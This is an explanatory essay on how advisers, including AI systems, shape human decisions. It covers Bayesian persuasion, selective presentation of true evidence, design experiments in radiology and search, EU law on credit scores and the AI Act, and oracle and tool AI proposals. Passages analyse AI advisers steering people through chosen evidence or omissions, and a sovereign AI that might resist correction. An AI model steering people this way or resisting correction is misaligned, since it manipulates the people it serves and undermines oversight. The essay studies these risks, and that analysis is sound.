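Cheap talk can still carry some information if the two sides' interests overlap, as Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982. Suppose a department's needs could be anything from £0 to £100 million, all equally likely. The minister wants to provide exactly what the department needs, while the department wants £10 million more than that. The minister can't believe a precise figure, because the department would always inflate it, but she can believe a report that its needs are "low" or "high". If "low" means less than £30 million and "high" means more, she will provide the average of the reported range, £15 million or £65 million.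 A department that needs exactly £30 million would like £40 million, which is £25 million from either amount, so it has no preference between the two reports. Departments that need less prefer "low" and those that need more prefer "high", so none has a reason to misreport.

If the department wanted £25 million or more on top of its needs, the minister would learn nothing even from these two words. With the smaller bias, she provides £50 million on average, the same as she would have provided with no report. Because she knows that the department exaggerates, her average spending does not rise, but she loses most of the detail that an honest department could have given her. To protect herself this way, she must know how the adviser's interests differ from her own, which is hard with an AI system whose aims nobody has stated or measured.

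### What silence reveals

Other advisers can stay silent but cannot lie, because anyone can check the facts they disclose. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom independently showed in 1981 that silence may not help them.

Suppose restaurants have hygiene scores from 1 to 10, all equally common, and can choose whether to display them. If none did, customers would assume an average of 5.5, so restaurants scoring 6 or more would gain by displaying theirs. Customers would then assume that the rest average 3, so those scoring 4 or 5 would display theirs too. This would continue until only restaurants scoring 1 had no certificate on display, and customers could work out their score from its absence. In the courtroom, a prosecutor who already knew the facts and could prove them would get 30 convictions, because the judge would treat his silence as evidence of innocence.

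*Bayesian persuasion models* (2025), a set of Duke University lecture slides, distinguishes the two situations by timing. Under voluntary disclosure, advisers decide what to reveal after seeing the facts, whereas the prosecutor in the original example chooses his procedure in advance and must report the result.

Silence protects an adviser again if there might be an innocent reason for it. If inspectors have visited only half of the restaurants, those scoring 1 to 4 can pass for uninspected ones by not displaying their certificates. Customers will assume that restaurants without a certificate score about 4.6 on average, so only those scoring 5 or more will display one.

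A doctor who reads an AI summary that doesn't mention heart failure can't tell whether the patient doesn't have it or the software left it out, because a summary has to leave out most of the record. Requiring every summary to cover a fixed list of items would make an omission informative, but only for the items on the list.

### Rival advisers

If the defence could also order tests, it would order more while the judge was only 50 per cent sure that each of the 60 flagged defendants was guilty, because clearing any of them would reduce convictions. The prosecutor would want further tests on anyone the judge was about to acquit without being certain of innocence. One side or the other can gain from another test until the judge knows the truth about everyone, at which point convictions have fallen to 30 and every verdict is correct.

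Matthew Gentzkow and Emir Kamenica later worked out when this reasoning holds. In *Competition in Persuasion* (2017), they found that adding advisers can increase or reduce the information a decision-maker gets, depending on which tests each adviser can run. The reasoning holds in general only if, roughly, each adviser can produce any evidence that the others could produce together. A defence lawyer who cannot afford a laboratory, or has no access to the police files, may be unable to expose the prosecutor's mixture.

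Two advisers aiming for the same outcome would also have no reason to correct each other. Even well-meaning advisers may miss the same things. GPT-5 and Gemini, for example, tended to omit the same points from cancer research papers. Some interface designers have tried to put competing advisers on the screen.

### Readers without time to check

All these limits on advisers assume a decision-maker who understands how the information was generated and responds to it rationally, as Kamenica (2019) states in a review of the field. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that their prosecutor does at least as well as he would in any other communication game, so 60 per cent is the highest conviction rate he can achieve. That ceiling holds only if the judge reasons this way.

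Suppose a case file contains 20 independent findings, each of which points towards guilt 60 per cent of the time if the defendant is guilty and 40 per cent if not. Before reading any of them, the judge puts the probability of guilt at 30 per cent. She has time to read five, and the prosecutor chooses which. If she treats the five as a random sample, she will convict whenever at least four point towards guilt, because four out of five would raise the probability to 59 per cent. The prosecutor can pick out at least four such findings from the 20 for 98 per cent of innocent defendants and practically all guilty ones. He therefore wins convictions in about 99 cases out of 100 while showing the judge only true findings.

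A judge who understood how her adviser had chosen the five findings would learn little from them, because almost every defendant's file contains five incriminating facts. Seeing them would raise her estimate of the probability of guilt only from 30 to 31 per cent, so she would acquit everyone and be right 70 per cent of the time. If she drew five findings at random herself, she would be right 74 per cent of the time without reading any more.

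The difference between no convictions and 99 comes entirely from whether the judge allows for the selection. *Unpriced Internal Externalities and Structural Inefficiency in Organizations* (2026) argues that decision support should be evaluated against the information, options and computing demands that people actually face, because facts held somewhere in an organisation may be out of reach when someone has to decide. By that standard, a judge's right to open the full file protects her only if she has time to read it. Having an AI agent read it for her may not solve the problem, because such agents can process only a limited amount of text at once, a limit that *Artificial Organisations* (2026) compares to people's limited attention.

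It may also be impossible to calculate a correct response. Tadepalli's post *Bayesian persuasion* applies the courtroom model to persuasive AI, and an objection in the discussion of the post is that in most real cases nobody could list all the possible states of the world. A judge choosing between "guilty" and "innocent" has only two to consider, but someone asking a chatbot which company to invest in has far more, and cannot know the procedure that produced the answer.

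### A test of effective authority

One can measure an adviser's effective authority, without knowing what anyone intended, by changing only its output and counting how often decisions change. But comparing two totals can understate the count. The doctors who treated 60 of 100 patients when the screen showed high risk treated 25 when it showed low risk, so the screen affected at least 35 decisions. If the 25 are all different patients from the 60, because some doctors react against the screen, it affected 85. Having each doctor judge the same disguised case twice, some weeks apart and with different outputs, would help find the actual number. Doctors also change their minds for no particular reason, so some cases should be repeated with the output unchanged to show how often that happens.

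The choice of alternative output also determines what is measured. Reversing a diagnosis measures how much power the adviser could have, while switching between two reasonable summaries of the same record measures how much the decision depends on the designer's choices.

Even a careful count cannot separate useful information from steering, as the example of the judge shows. Consider three investigations that all flag every guilty defendant but flag different shares of the innocent.

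| Innocent defendants flagged | Verdicts that change if the report changes | Correct verdicts | Gain over no investigation | Shortfall from complete evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 of 100 | 100 | 30 | 0 |
| 1/7 | 100 of 100 | 90 | 20 | 10 |
| 3/7 | 100 of 100 | 70 | 0 | 30 |

In all three cases the judge follows every report, so the investigator has complete effective authority. Whether the judge benefits depends on how her decisions compare with those she would have made without the investigator. This comparison is close to what economists call the value of information. The National Academies' *Intelligence Analysis* (2011) recommends that analysts start from the choices their client faces and ask how much each possible finding would help identify the best choice.

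But an adviser can be useful and still steer. The investigation that flags one-seventh of the innocent helps the judge reach 20 more correct verdicts than she would alone, but it also leads her to convict ten people whom the complete evidence would have cleared. Finding those ten requires comparing her verdicts with the ones she would reach after seeing all the evidence.

That shortfall does not show whether anyone intended it, since a laboratory with poor equipment might flag one-seventh of innocent people by mistake. To test for intent, an experimenter would hold the evidence fixed and change what the adviser or its owner stands to gain. Werner and colleagues did something similar when they secretly told a shopping assistant which novel to favour. If the output changes with the owner's interest, poor equipment can't be the whole explanation.

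Outside a model, nobody has a list of who is guilty. A hospital could instead ask some doctors to read the entire record for a random sample of patients and compare their decisions with those of colleagues who saw only the AI summary. It would need two doctors to read each full record independently, because doctors disagree even after reading the same pages. Without knowing how often they disagree, the hospital might blame the summary for ordinary differences of opinion.

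## Designs meant to leave the judgment with the person

If a hospital found that AI summaries were steering its doctors, it could switch the summaries off, but the doctors would then have to read every record themselves. To keep the AI's analysis but leave the judgment to the person, designers have tried delaying the analysis, adding warnings, withholding recommendations, restoring what the AI left out and bringing in a second adviser.

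### Judging first and seeing the aid afterwards

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration requires mammogram readers to examine each image without help before they see the marks from computer-aided detection software, so the marks cannot sway their first reading. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, tested this order on briefly trained students, who judged 1,000 mammograms under each arrangement tested. In the 100 images that contained a cancer, the software marked the cancer correctly in 60, marked the wrong place in 20 and marked nothing in the other 20. It also marked 225 of the 900 healthy images.

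In the first experiment, students could ask for the marks after giving an initial answer. They asked only 34 per cent of the time, and were not significantly more likely to ask when there was a cancer. They missed more cancers than with the marks shown from the start (32 per cent instead of 26) but raised fewer false alarms (17 per cent instead of 30). An optional aid may have little influence because people don't use it.

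In the second experiment, students always saw the marks after their initial answer and could then change it. They missed 21 per cent of cancers, compared with 29 per cent when the marks appeared from the start, and raised about as many false alarms. But they missed more of the correctly marked cancers (11 per cent instead of 6). Kunar suggests that students who had already ruled out a cancer may have dismissed a mark that contradicted them.

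The improvement came mainly from images with a mark in the wrong place, and may not mean the students were judging more independently. They spent about half a second on the second look, too little time for a new search. Kunar's explanation is that they took the mark as a sign that they had missed something. The students never had to say where the cancer was, so a changed answer of "cancer" counted as correct even if they were looking at the wrong place. A radiologist who ordered a biopsy of the wrongly marked area could still miss the tumour.

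Judging first also becomes less useful as the software improves, because it helps with cancers the software doesn't mark but does harm with those it marks correctly. If people reacted the same way to better software, the harm would outweigh the help once the software correctly marked more than about 74 to 85 per cent of cancers, depending on how Kunar averaged the different kinds of image. People may also search less carefully the first time if they know help is coming. Kunar cites an eye-tracking study by Du-Crow and colleagues that found this.

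### Warnings and alternating order

Warnings about wrong marks had mixed results in Kunar and Watson's mammogram experiments. Warnings about biased search results worked better. Epstein and colleagues tested them with pages about David Cameron and Ed Miliband, the rivals to be prime minister in Britain's 2015 election. With no warning, a biased order raised the number of people choosing the favoured candidate by 39.0 per cent. A banner saying which candidate the order favoured cut the increase to 22.1 per cent. Adding a label to each result to show whom it favoured cut the increase to 13.8 per cent. People who saw the labels spent more time further down the list, especially from the sixteenth result, where the labels switched to the other candidate.

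Some of the reduction may have come from people reacting against the attempt to influence them. The detailed warnings also led more people to move away from the favoured candidate. If people tend to turn against whoever a warning names, a false warning could itself steer them.

A company that had biased its results on purpose would be unlikely to add warnings to them, so Epstein and colleagues propose that an independent browser extension do it. In their experiment, four people rated how strongly each page favoured either candidate. Rating pages automatically on any topic would be much harder, and the paper cites research in which even trained people correctly identified biased language less than 60 per cent of the time.

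Epstein and colleagues conclude that only alternating between the candidates removed the effect completely. This is partly true by definition, because an alternating list favours neither candidate and they used it as the baseline for the biased lists. Still, alternation has the practical advantage that readers don't have to do anything.

The drawback of the alternating list is that someone must decide how many sides there are and which pages belong to each. One side also has to come first, and the list leaned slightly towards Cameron by the paper's measure. Equal treatment is less suitable for a medical question on which 19 of 20 studies agree than for two candidates.

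### Evidence without a recommendation

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) proposes a more thorough change called **evaluative AI**. Miller compares a friend who responds to difficult decisions by always announcing the best choice and then defending it with one who asks which choices the person is considering and gives evidence for and against each. Most decision support works like the first friend, and Miller wants it to work like the second.

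The aim is to prevent fixation, in which people settle on one possibility and look only for evidence that supports it. Miller cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who fixated on their first idea did badly, and those who simply kept an open mind did little better. The best trainees quickly formed a view and then looked for evidence against it.

Miller's example is a tool for diagnosing skin lesions. It narrows seven possible diagnoses to three, and the doctor chooses which to explore. The lesion's location, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding support a diagnosis of one type of skin cancer, while its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour count against it. The doctor then weighs this evidence and makes the diagnosis.

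Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested the idea with 302 people, who judged whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. The software calculated how far each feature of a house supported each price band:

weight of evidence = ln [ P(feature | this band) / P(feature | the other bands) ]

Suppose 60 per cent of high-priced houses are well built, compared with 20 per cent of the others. Good construction has a weight of ln(0.6/0.2), or about 1.1, in favour of a high price. If 10 per cent of high-priced houses lack air conditioning, compared with 40 per cent of the others, its absence has a weight of ln(0.1/0.4), or about −1.4. The two weights add up to about −0.3, slightly against a high price.

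The table shows how people did with three versions of the software. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability people gave an answer and the result (1 if the answer was right, 0 if it was wrong), so lower is better.

| What people saw | Agreed with the model when it was wrong | Disagreed when it was right | Brier score | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's prediction and the evidence on it | 74% | 18% | 0.29 | 17.9 min |
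| The same evidence without the prediction | 54% | 41% | 0.30 | 18.6 min |
| Evidence for and against all three price bands | 53% | 24% | 0.27 | 18.1 min |

Evidence on all three bands made people much less likely to follow the model into a mistake, and it took no longer. But the researchers had chosen houses so that the model was wrong half the time, which rewards people for resisting it. Compared with the group that saw a prediction, people with the full evidence followed 21 percentage points fewer wrong predictions and rejected 7 points more right ones. Even if everyone who rejected a wrong prediction then chose the right price, showing the prediction would produce more correct answers once the model was right more than about 76 per cent of the time. If they chose at random between the other two prices, the figure would be 61 per cent. (Both assume that people would react to a better model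 in the same way.)

The results were less encouraging in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024), which used a model that was right on 15 of 20 cases. The 375 participants, all in Germany, estimated how likely each of four people was to earn more than the median income. They could see 20 facts about each person, such as age, education and part-time work.

| Help | Brier score | Seconds per case |
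|---|---|---|
| None | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommended probability | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence for and against | 0.185 | 56 |
| Both | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence for and against, on request | 0.230 | 52 |
| Model alone | 0.178 | – |

The group that could request evidence came closest to Miller's design and had the worst score, not far from the 0.25 that anyone could get by always answering "50 per cent". Kornowicz compared the groups with a rank-based test and found no significant difference (p = 0.154). But this group's average was 0.057 worse than that of the group with recommendations (95 per cent confidence interval about 0.02 to 0.09), so the design may have made people's estimates worse. This gap is probably somewhat exaggerated because it is the largest of ten possible comparisons.

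Only 63 per cent of the participants who could request evidence opened it in every round. It is also unclear whether the evidence made people think harder. When explaining how they had reached their estimates, these participants mentioned 1.6 facts on average, while those without help mentioned about three. Kornowicz suggests that people were leaving some of the thinking to the software.

Benk and Miller found that people given recommendations needed less evidence to reach a decision, though their overall performance didn't change. That supports withholding recommendations even if doing so doesn't improve scores. But someone who prefers evaluative AI for this reason should be prepared to accept less accurate decisions when the model is good.

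### Restoring what the machine left out

A filter could have a button that restores everything it removed. *ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a tool for investigating computer security alerts. The tool selects the most relevant information about an alert and shows evidence for and against each type of attack, but doesn't recommend an answer. Thirteen people, only one of whom had used an intrusion detection system before, classified four alerts in each of three conditions.

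| Information on the screen | Correct | Seconds per alert |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 65% | 187 |
| Only what the AI selected | 87% | 142 |
| The AI's selection, with the option to restore the rest | 65% | 183 |

The filter helped, but letting people undo it seems to have eliminated the benefit. All the extra mistakes were on the harder alerts. People who can see more may have more irrelevant details to misread, although experts might be better at ignoring them. The option to restore information always came last, with the same four alerts for everyone, so tiredness or harder alerts may explain some of the decline.

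Designers can also show which facts a machine used, so that people can spot what is missing. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023), 193 people chose between two uninhabited vehicles for each of 120 missions. An automated aid recommended one vehicle, but it sometimes left out a thunderstorm or other hazard on the route, or miscalculated its effect. The map showed every hazard, and a more transparent version of the aid also showed which ones it had taken into account.

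The extra information made decisions faster and more accurate overall. Without it, people rejected more good advice from an aid that was 65 per cent reliable than from one that was 90 per cent reliable, and the transparent version removed this difference. But people still accepted more bad advice from the more reliable aid, even though they could have found the missing thunderstorm by comparing the display with the map.

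### A second adviser

A person who can't judge one adviser's evidence may be able to compare it with another's. In theory, competing advisers reveal the most when each can produce any evidence that the others could. In practice, some hospitals have long had two radiologists read each mammogram. Kunar describes earlier experiments in which pairs of people missed fewer cancers than individuals did. Pairs who looked at the image together got better at telling cancer from healthy tissue, while pairs who worked separately benefited from requiring less evidence to identify a cancer.

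A second reader helps less when both readers tend to make the same mistakes. Kunar cites a test in a working clinic in which trained readers missed an inserted cancer 30 per cent of the time. If two such readers made independent mistakes, and either could recall the patient, they would both miss only 9 per cent of cancers. But if 20 of every 100 cancers are practically invisible, and each reader independently misses 10 of the other 80, they will both miss about 21. AI advisers that learned from similar data may also share mistakes.

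When advisers disagree, the person has another decision to make. In discussions after the security experiment, participants described the condition with restorable information as two versions of the same assistant, one using all the information and the other only the most relevant facts. The two versions agreed on easy alerts, and everyone was right. When the alerts were hard, the versions' evidence differed or was uncertain, and some participants followed the assistant while others relied on their own reading. A second human reader is also expensive, and Kunar doubts that Britain can keep using two radiologists per mammogram as more women need screening.

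### The choices that remain

The main objection to all these designs is that someone still has to choose what goes on the screen. Miller's skin-lesion tool rules out four diagnoses before the doctor begins. Le and colleagues selected six of the 28 facts available about each house, and Kornowicz had the language model GPT-4o put the evidence into words. People may also be able to work out a recommendation that isn't shown. If all three price bands are equally likely to begin with, the model's prediction is the band with the highest total weight of evidence, so anyone can find it by adding up the weights.

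Wrong evidence can also mislead people as much as a wrong recommendation can. For one house in the experiment by Le and colleagues, the evidence pointed to a medium price when the true price was high, and every participant chose "medium". The misleading evidence was accidental, but a company could present such evidence on purpose.

Defenders of these designs can reply that the screen can show the designer's choices, vary them or let the user control them. The experiments give this reply some support, though the evidence is stronger for some of these remedies than for others.

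Showing people the choices a system made in presenting information helps those who have a reason to look. Labels on search results removed about two-thirds of the effect of a biased order, but showing which hazards an aid had counted did not stop people from trusting a reliable aid too much. Giving users control has worked less well. Students usually declined to see the marks on mammograms, more than a third of Kornowicz's participants did not always open the evidence, and people who could restore information about security alerts did no better than those who had seen everything from the start. A doctor who can choose which diagnosis to explore also doesn't control which evidence the software lists for it.

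Varying the choices between users requires the least effort from them. If a search engine showed Cameron's pages first to half of voters and Miliband's first to the other half, the two biases would roughly cancel out in the total vote. The company could also compare the two groups to measure how much the order mattered. But each voter would still have seen a biased list. Similarly, varying summaries between doctors would not help a patient whose doctor saw the more misleading version.

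### Time, and the value of following the aid

People usually take longer when more of the judgment is left to them. At the speeds in Kornowicz's experiment, someone could assess about 87 cases an hour with a recommendation and 70 with evidence on request. In a hospital or welfare office, that difference would keep 17 more people waiting each hour. Le and colleagues found no such delay, so any slowdown probably depends on the task and on how the software presents the evidence.

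Miller intends evaluative AI for important, infrequent decisions when there is time to explore the options, which would exclude a pilot in a stall or a Patriot crew with one minute to decide. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) argues, however, that software that combines information for doctors without telling them what to do could help them even under the time pressure of a medical emergency, and leave them more control.

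People with a good aid may also do worse by thinking for themselves. Kornowicz's participants who could request evidence would have made better estimates by copying the model, which scored 0.178 compared with their 0.230 (lower is better). In the security experiment, the AI alone was right 75 per cent of the time, ten percentage points more often than people who could restore the information it had left out. Le and colleagues cite studies in which radiologists who judged an image before seeing the AI's advice made less use of that advice, even though the AI was more accurate.

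Following the aid more closely would have improved the average result in these cases, but people can do so for poor reasons. *Show me the evidence* (2026) points out that they may rely too heavily on AI to avoid responsibility for a decision, and showing them more evidence would not remove that motive. A radiologist who always followed an accurate system might find more cancers than one who often overruled it, but would not catch its mistakes or notice if the vendor had changed its settings to sell more biopsies.

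## How European law separates preparing a decision from making it

Lawmakers have to decide when software has taken over so much of a person's judgment that stricter rules should apply. The European Union's data protection law restricts decisions that machines make alone. The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, exempts some software from its stricter rules because the software only prepares a decision.

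### How a credit score became a decision

A lender refused a loan to a German woman, known in court as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a private company that scores people on how likely they are to repay. OQ asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase the parts she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her that her score was 85.96 per cent and outlined its method, but it kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

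That last point mattered because Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may make such a decision only if a contract requires it, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. The person can then ask for meaningful information about the logic involved, have a human step in, and contest the result. If SCHUFA had made no decision, it did not owe OQ that information.

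The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint. She appealed, and the administrative court in Wiesbaden asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether producing a score could itself be an automated decision. On 7 December 2023, in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU ruled that it is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score.

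The CJEU reasoned that the word "decision" in Article 22 is broad enough to include calculating the probability that someone will repay. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA calculated it automatically. Whether the score significantly affected OQ depended on what lenders did with it, and on this point the CJEU relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks almost always refuse a consumer's loan application when the score is too low.

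The CJEU also considered what would follow if it treated the score as only a "preparatory act". OQ could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would not have made a decision. The bank could not give her one either, because it receives only the score. Companies could then avoid Article 22 by dividing a decision between them.

The ruling did not ban credit scores, which may still qualify for one of the three exceptions. Germany has a law on the use of such scores, but the Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that the law met the requirements of Article 22.

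### An answer that depends on the lender

Suppose SCHUFA sends the same score to two banks. One refuses everybody below 90 per cent, and the other treats the score as one factor among several. Calculating the score is an automated decision in the first case and perhaps not in the second. The CJEU thus judged by how the bank behaved rather than by its formal authority, which is close to asking who has effective authority.

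The evidence the CJEU relied on doesn't quite measure how strongly a lender draws on a score. A bank that refuses nearly every applicant with a low score may be following the score, or its own records might have led it to refuse many of them anyway. The CJEU also set no minimum for how strong this reliance must be. Refusal in "almost all cases" is clearly enough, but a court could rule either way on a bank that refused 70 per cent of applicants with low scores.

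In *To Score Is to Decide* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), the legal scholar Nathan Genicot welcomes the ruling but raises a practical objection. A credit agency has to tell people about automated decisions before it processes their data, when it may not yet know how a lender will use the score. Employers and insurers may use it too. One solution he suggests is to treat every credit agency's score as a decision. He cites the US Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires agencies to disclose people's scores and the main factors that lowered them, however the scores are used.

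Genicot's solution would make everyone's legal position clear, but it would also extend Article 22's prohibition to scores that barely influence anyone. The American rule avoids this problem because it requires disclosure whether or not a score counts as a decision.

### Four exemptions in the AI Act

The AI Act lists uses of AI in eight areas, including hiring, credit, public benefits, migration and the courts. Software intended for a listed use is "high-risk", and its provider, usually the company that developed it, must meet requirements such as accuracy and human oversight. Article 6(3) exempts software that performs any one of four kinds of task. The examples below come from the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published on 19 May 2026.

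| Exempt task | Example that qualifies | Example that does not |
|---|---|---|
| A narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by grade level | Labelling documents "useful" or "less useful" |
| Improving the result of a completed human activity | Correcting the grammar of a finished asylum decision | Proposing a substantially different decision |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions, without replacing or influencing them unless a person properly reviews the case | Finding inconsistencies in a teacher's past grading | Inferring criteria from past decisions and proposing a new assessment |
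| A preparatory task | Finding the laws and guidance relevant to a benefits claim | Recommending whether to grant the claim |

Article 6(3) is based on the idea that exempt software poses no significant risk of harm, in part because it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. The European Commission does not treat this idea as a fifth condition, but it wants providers to interpret the four conditions narrowly and in light of it. A preparatory task should therefore have very little effect on the assessment that follows.

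Taken literally, the exemption leaves little room for useful software. It suits programs that save time without changing what the official concludes, but a program that finds a forgotten medical report is useful partly because it may change the official's decision.

Software that profiles people can't use any of the exemptions. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or performance at work. Grouping people by age or height is not necessarily profiling. A program that looks for inconsistencies in a company's hiring could qualify for the third exemption, but not if it also evaluated the recruiters' personal characteristics.

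### The Commission's narrow reading

The European Commission states that a provider can't escape the high-risk category "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement", such as leaving the final decision to a person. In one of its examples, software flags benefit claims that may be fraudulent, and an official investigates each one. The software is still high-risk because the flag determines who faces extra scrutiny and delay. A provider can still cite the person's role as evidence that the software's task is procedural or preparatory.

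The Commission also distinguishes sorting from scoring and ranking. Software may put visa documents into fixed folders and mark exact duplicates, but it loses the exemption if it ranks the documents by importance, hides any of them or suggests what to do next. In hiring, software may convert file formats or put degrees into standard categories. Software that produces suitability scores, rankings or shortlists is high-risk even if recruiters can overrule it. The Commission explains that "analysis that influences access to later stages operates de facto as filtering". In the earlier example of a manager who has time to read only 20 of 200 applications, the ranking likewise determines which 180 go unread.

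But the Commission's distinction depends more on whether a system evaluates applicants than on how much it influences the manager. A list in order of arrival also determines which applications the manager reads, yet it would probably count as sorting because it involves no judgement of the applicants. The person in position 150 on that list is no more likely to get an interview than the person in position 150 of a ranking, but someone who controls a ranking can choose who is placed there.

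Software that highlights word-for-word differences between an asylum seeker's two statements may be exempt, but not if it describes the differences as reasons to doubt the person. Even without that description, an official might draw the same conclusion from the highlighting.

Providers can't avoid the rules by dividing a program into harmless-looking parts. If the parts together materially influence decisions about individuals, the European Commission treats them as one system. Providers judge for themselves whether they qualify for an exemption, but under the draft they must document their reasons and register the software in an EU database. National authorities can check the classification and fine companies that misclassify software to avoid the rules.

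These guidelines are not binding, and only the CJEU can interpret the Act authoritatively. According to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, the consultation on the draft ran until 23 July 2026, and the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year. It does not appear to have done so by early December.

The high-risk rules do not apply yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which came into force in July 2026, postponed them. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the rules for the listed uses will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The rules for AI in products covered by EU safety legislation will apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. In the meantime, someone who objects to a score can still rely on Article 22 of the GDPR.

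### Testing use and testing purpose

The two laws ask about different people at different times.

| | GDPR, after the SCHUFA ruling | AI Act, Article 6(3) |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | How strongly does the recipient rely on the output? | What task does the provider intend the software to perform? |
| Main evidence | What recipients do | Instructions, advertising and technical documents |
| When someone can answer | Often only after people have used the output | Before the software goes on sale |
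| Consequence | A ban, unless an exception applies, and a right to an explanation | Permission to sell, subject to safety requirements |

The GDPR and the AI Act can treat the same credit score differently. Under the GDPR, a score that lenders barely look at is probably not a decision. Under the AI Act, software that scores people for loans is high-risk however little the lender relies on it, because credit scoring is on the Act's list of high-risk uses and involves profiling. In the draft, the European Commission adds that this is true even if one company produces the score and another uses it. SCHUFA's argument that its customers made the decisions would therefore not help it under either law if those customers relied heavily on its scores.

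The opposite can happen with software that a provider designed for filing or searching. An overworked official might start to follow its output without checking it. The GDPR test could cover this, but the AI Act test might not, since the provider's intentions haven't changed.

However, the European Commission considers a provider's sales materials as well as its instructions, and would ignore a clause excluding high-risk uses if the provider's advertising promoted them. An organisation that makes exempt software high-risk by changing its purpose can become subject to the provider's obligations. But the Commission doesn't explain when gradually increasing reliance on software amounts to a new purpose.

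### Software that only summarises

Suppose an employer receives 300 job applications, and software writes a short summary of each one without scoring, ranking or recommending anybody. A manager reads the summaries, rejects 250 people and then reads the other 50 applications in full.

Under the GDPR, each summary might count as a decision about the person it describes. The manager saw nothing else about the 250 people who missed out, so the software arguably played the determining role. But the manager had to weigh up what each summary contained, whereas a bank that refuses nearly every applicant with a low score is following the score. A court could reasonably hold that the manager made all 250 decisions.

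It is also harder to prove that a manager relied on a summary than on a score. Anyone with a bank's records can count how often low scores lead to refusals, but a summary has no high or low value to compare with the decision. An investigator would have to give managers different summaries of the same application and see whether their decisions changed, as in the earlier test of effective authority.

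The CJEU's concern about gaps in protection is also weaker if the employer runs the software itself, because rejected applicants then have only one organisation to ask for an explanation. A recruitment agency that wrote summaries and sold them to employers would look much more like SCHUFA.

The AI Act's list includes analysing job applications, so the provider would need an exemption. The European Commission's examples are mixed. It would exempt software that summarises medical reports for an official deciding on healthcare benefits, as long as the official also reviews the relevant information in the reports. It would exempt neutral summaries of asylum interviews, but not summaries that assess the applicant's credibility or connect their statements to the law. It is more cautious about courts. Software that only transcribes hearings falls outside the rules, but the Commission warns that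 this could change if the software also summarised or selected the key arguments.

A few words could make a big difference for job applications. Here are three descriptions of the same invented nurse, with the treatment each would probably receive under the draft.

| Summary | Probable treatment |
|---|---|
| "Ward nurse, 2018 to 2023. Lists no employer for 2024." | Exempt, if managers also check the application |
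| "Five years of relevant experience. Unexplained gap in 2024." | Doubtful, because it judges what is relevant and draws attention to a possible problem |
| "Experienced nurse, but the recent gap is a concern." | High-risk, because it evaluates the applicant |

A language model could produce all three in one afternoon unless its provider tightly controlled the wording. The third would probably also count as profiling, which would rule out an exemption whatever the manager did afterwards.

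Even the first summary depends on a choice of facts. It could have mentioned the nurse's specialist training instead of the missing employer. Similarly, two accurate summaries of one patient's record can lead a doctor to different treatments. The Commission's draft seems inconsistent on this point. Software that labels a document "less useful" loses the exemption for procedural tasks, although anyone can still read the document in the file. Leaving the document out of a summary involves much the same judgement, and the reader may never know the document exists.

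The Commission's safeguard is that the official reviews the original reports, but the manager in this example did not review the 250 rejected applications. The provider has a case for an exemption if the software's instructions tell managers to read every application, even though this employer ignored them. That case is much weaker if the provider's advertisements promise that managers will no longer have to read applications. Many companies would be tempted to do both, but the Commission expects providers to describe the limits on a product's use consistently in everything they publish about it.

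## Proposals to limit advanced AI to answering and predicting

European lawmakers made their distinction with present-day software in mind. Some AI researchers have proposed a similar one for systems that may come to understand the world much better than people do. Such a system would answer questions and make predictions, and people would act on what it tells them.

### Oracles, genies and sovereigns

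The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the usual terms in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. An **oracle** answers questions. A **genie** carries out a command, then waits for another. A **sovereign** pursues a broad goal without waiting for orders. In an epidemic, an oracle might tell a health ministry which vaccine is likely to work, and a genie would make and deliver that vaccine when the ministry asked. A sovereign with the goal of protecting public health would make and deliver the vaccine without being asked, and do anything else it judged useful.

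The safety argument for the oracle is that its answers change the world only if somebody acts on them. People can check an answer, put the question to another system or do nothing. A genie that misunderstands a command may do serious damage before anyone notices, and a sovereign with a badly specified goal might resist correction. The oracle's designers also have an easier task, since they don't have to write down everything people value before switching it on.

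Bostrom did not think this settled the matter, partly because an oracle would give enormous power to whoever controlled it. How far an oracle differs from a genie also depends on the questions it is given. Answering "Which vaccine is likely to work?" involves information analysis, while answering "What should we do next?" involves decision selection. If a ministry asked the second question every morning and always followed the answer, its oracle would be close to a genie, except that civil servants would carry out the decisions.

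### The argument over tool AI

Two years before Bostrom's book, Holden Karnofsky proposed a system with no aims in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, was explaining why he would not recommend a research organisation that hoped to make advanced AI safe by giving it the right goals. He put the chance of disaster from such an AI above 90 per cent, even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the safety argument.

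Karnofsky preferred what he called **tool AI**, and his example was Google Maps. It scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic, displays the best one and lets the user ask for another. The program does not measure success by whether drivers follow its directions, so nothing in it rewards misleading them. Karnofsky thought that programmers could build far more capable systems the same way, because working out the best action and carrying it out are separate steps.

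| | Step 1 | Step 2 |
|---|---|---|
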